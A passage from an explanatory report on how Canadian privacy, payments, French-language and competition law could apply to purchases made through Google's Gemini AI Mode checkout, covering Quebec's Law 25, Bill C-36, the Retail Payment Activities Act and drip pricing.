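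Quebec's Law 25, which took effect in stages between 2022 and 2024, is stricter. Before using technology to profile people, a company must tell them and explain how to turn the profiling on, so it should be off by default. Profiling includes analysing someone's interests or behaviour, so the rule could apply if Gemini uses past purchases to choose products. Companies must also tell people when software alone makes a decision about them. In direct checkout, the buyer decides whether to purchase, but this rule could apply if a shop's fraud software rejected an order without human review.

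Law 25 also carries penalties of up to C$25 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for the most serious offences. Under PIPEDA, the federal Commissioner can investigate and recommend changes but can't impose a fine.

The government introduced Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026 to replace PIPEDA's privacy rules. It is the government's third attempt at such a reform in six years. The new law would still rely on consent, according to the law firm Fasken (*Bill C-36*, 2026). The House of Commons had not begun the second-reading debate by late July (Parliament of Canada, *C-36*, 2026). In September, Rijo expected the autumn session to decide the bill's future (*Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, 2026).

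Rijo reports penalties of up to $10 million or 3 per cent of global revenue, while Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) gives $25 million or 5 per cent. The two figures probably apply to different levels of offence, as in the government's previous bill. Neither penalty helps a buyer this winter, because the law isn't in effect yet. Parliament Audit cites law professor Michael Geist's estimate that it won't be until about 2030.

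### Does the Bank of Canada supervise Google Pay?

The Bank of Canada has supervised payment companies under the Retail Payment Activities Act since September 2025. It is unclear whether that includes the Google company behind Google Pay in Canada. The Bank publishes a register of the companies it supervises, which anyone can search for the company named in Google Pay's Canadian terms.

The law covers companies that hold customers' money, store payment details for later use, or pass on payment instructions. Google Pay appears to do the last two, so the law may cover it. But a listing in the register would only show that the Bank supervises the company's payment business, not that the Bank has approved direct checkout.

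Supervision would do little to directly help a buyer whose jacket leaks. The Act requires companies to keep their systems reliable and protect any customer funds they hold, but it doesn't give buyers a right to a refund. In direct checkout, the shop's payment processor charges the card, so Google may never hold the buyer's money.

### Can the service be English-only in Quebec?

Quebec's Charter of the French Language gives consumers the right to be informed and served in French by businesses that sell to them. Schwartz quotes Google's English-only condition for checkout in AI Mode. Does that condition breach the Charter when a Montréal customer tries to buy a coat from Simons?

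Simons could point out that the customer can buy the same coat in French on its website, but the customer could reply that the right applies to the service they are using. It is also unclear whether Google, Simons or both would have to provide the French version. Quebec generally requires businesses to give customers a French version of a standard contract before the customer can choose one in another language, so Google's checkout may have to show the shop's terms in French first.

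### What regulators have said about AI that buys

Canada has no known consumer rule written specifically for AI agents that make purchases. In May 2026, the Competition Bureau, Canada's competition regulator, sent a paper to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026) discusses fake reviews, manipulative website design and prices set by algorithms. It mentions AI agents only as a tool the Bureau might use in its own investigations, to examine how websites influence people's choices.

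The Bureau told the OECD that it doesn't enforce consumer protection legislation, which is the job of various federal and provincial bodies. An Ontario buyer with a complaint about a refund should therefore go to the provincial ministry, and a Quebec buyer to the Office de la protection du consommateur. The Bureau does act against deceptive marketing, which could include false claims in Gemini's answers if they promote a product or a business.

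The Competition Bureau has also acted against "drip pricing", in which a company advertises a low price and adds compulsory fees later. The Competition Tribunal ordered the cinema chain Cineplex to pay nearly $39 million over an online booking fee. If Gemini showed the jacket at C$128 and the checkout then added a compulsory C$5 handling fee, the same law could apply, though the Bureau would have to determine whether Google or the shop was responsible for the C$128 price. Sellers may, however, leave sales tax out of an advertised price.
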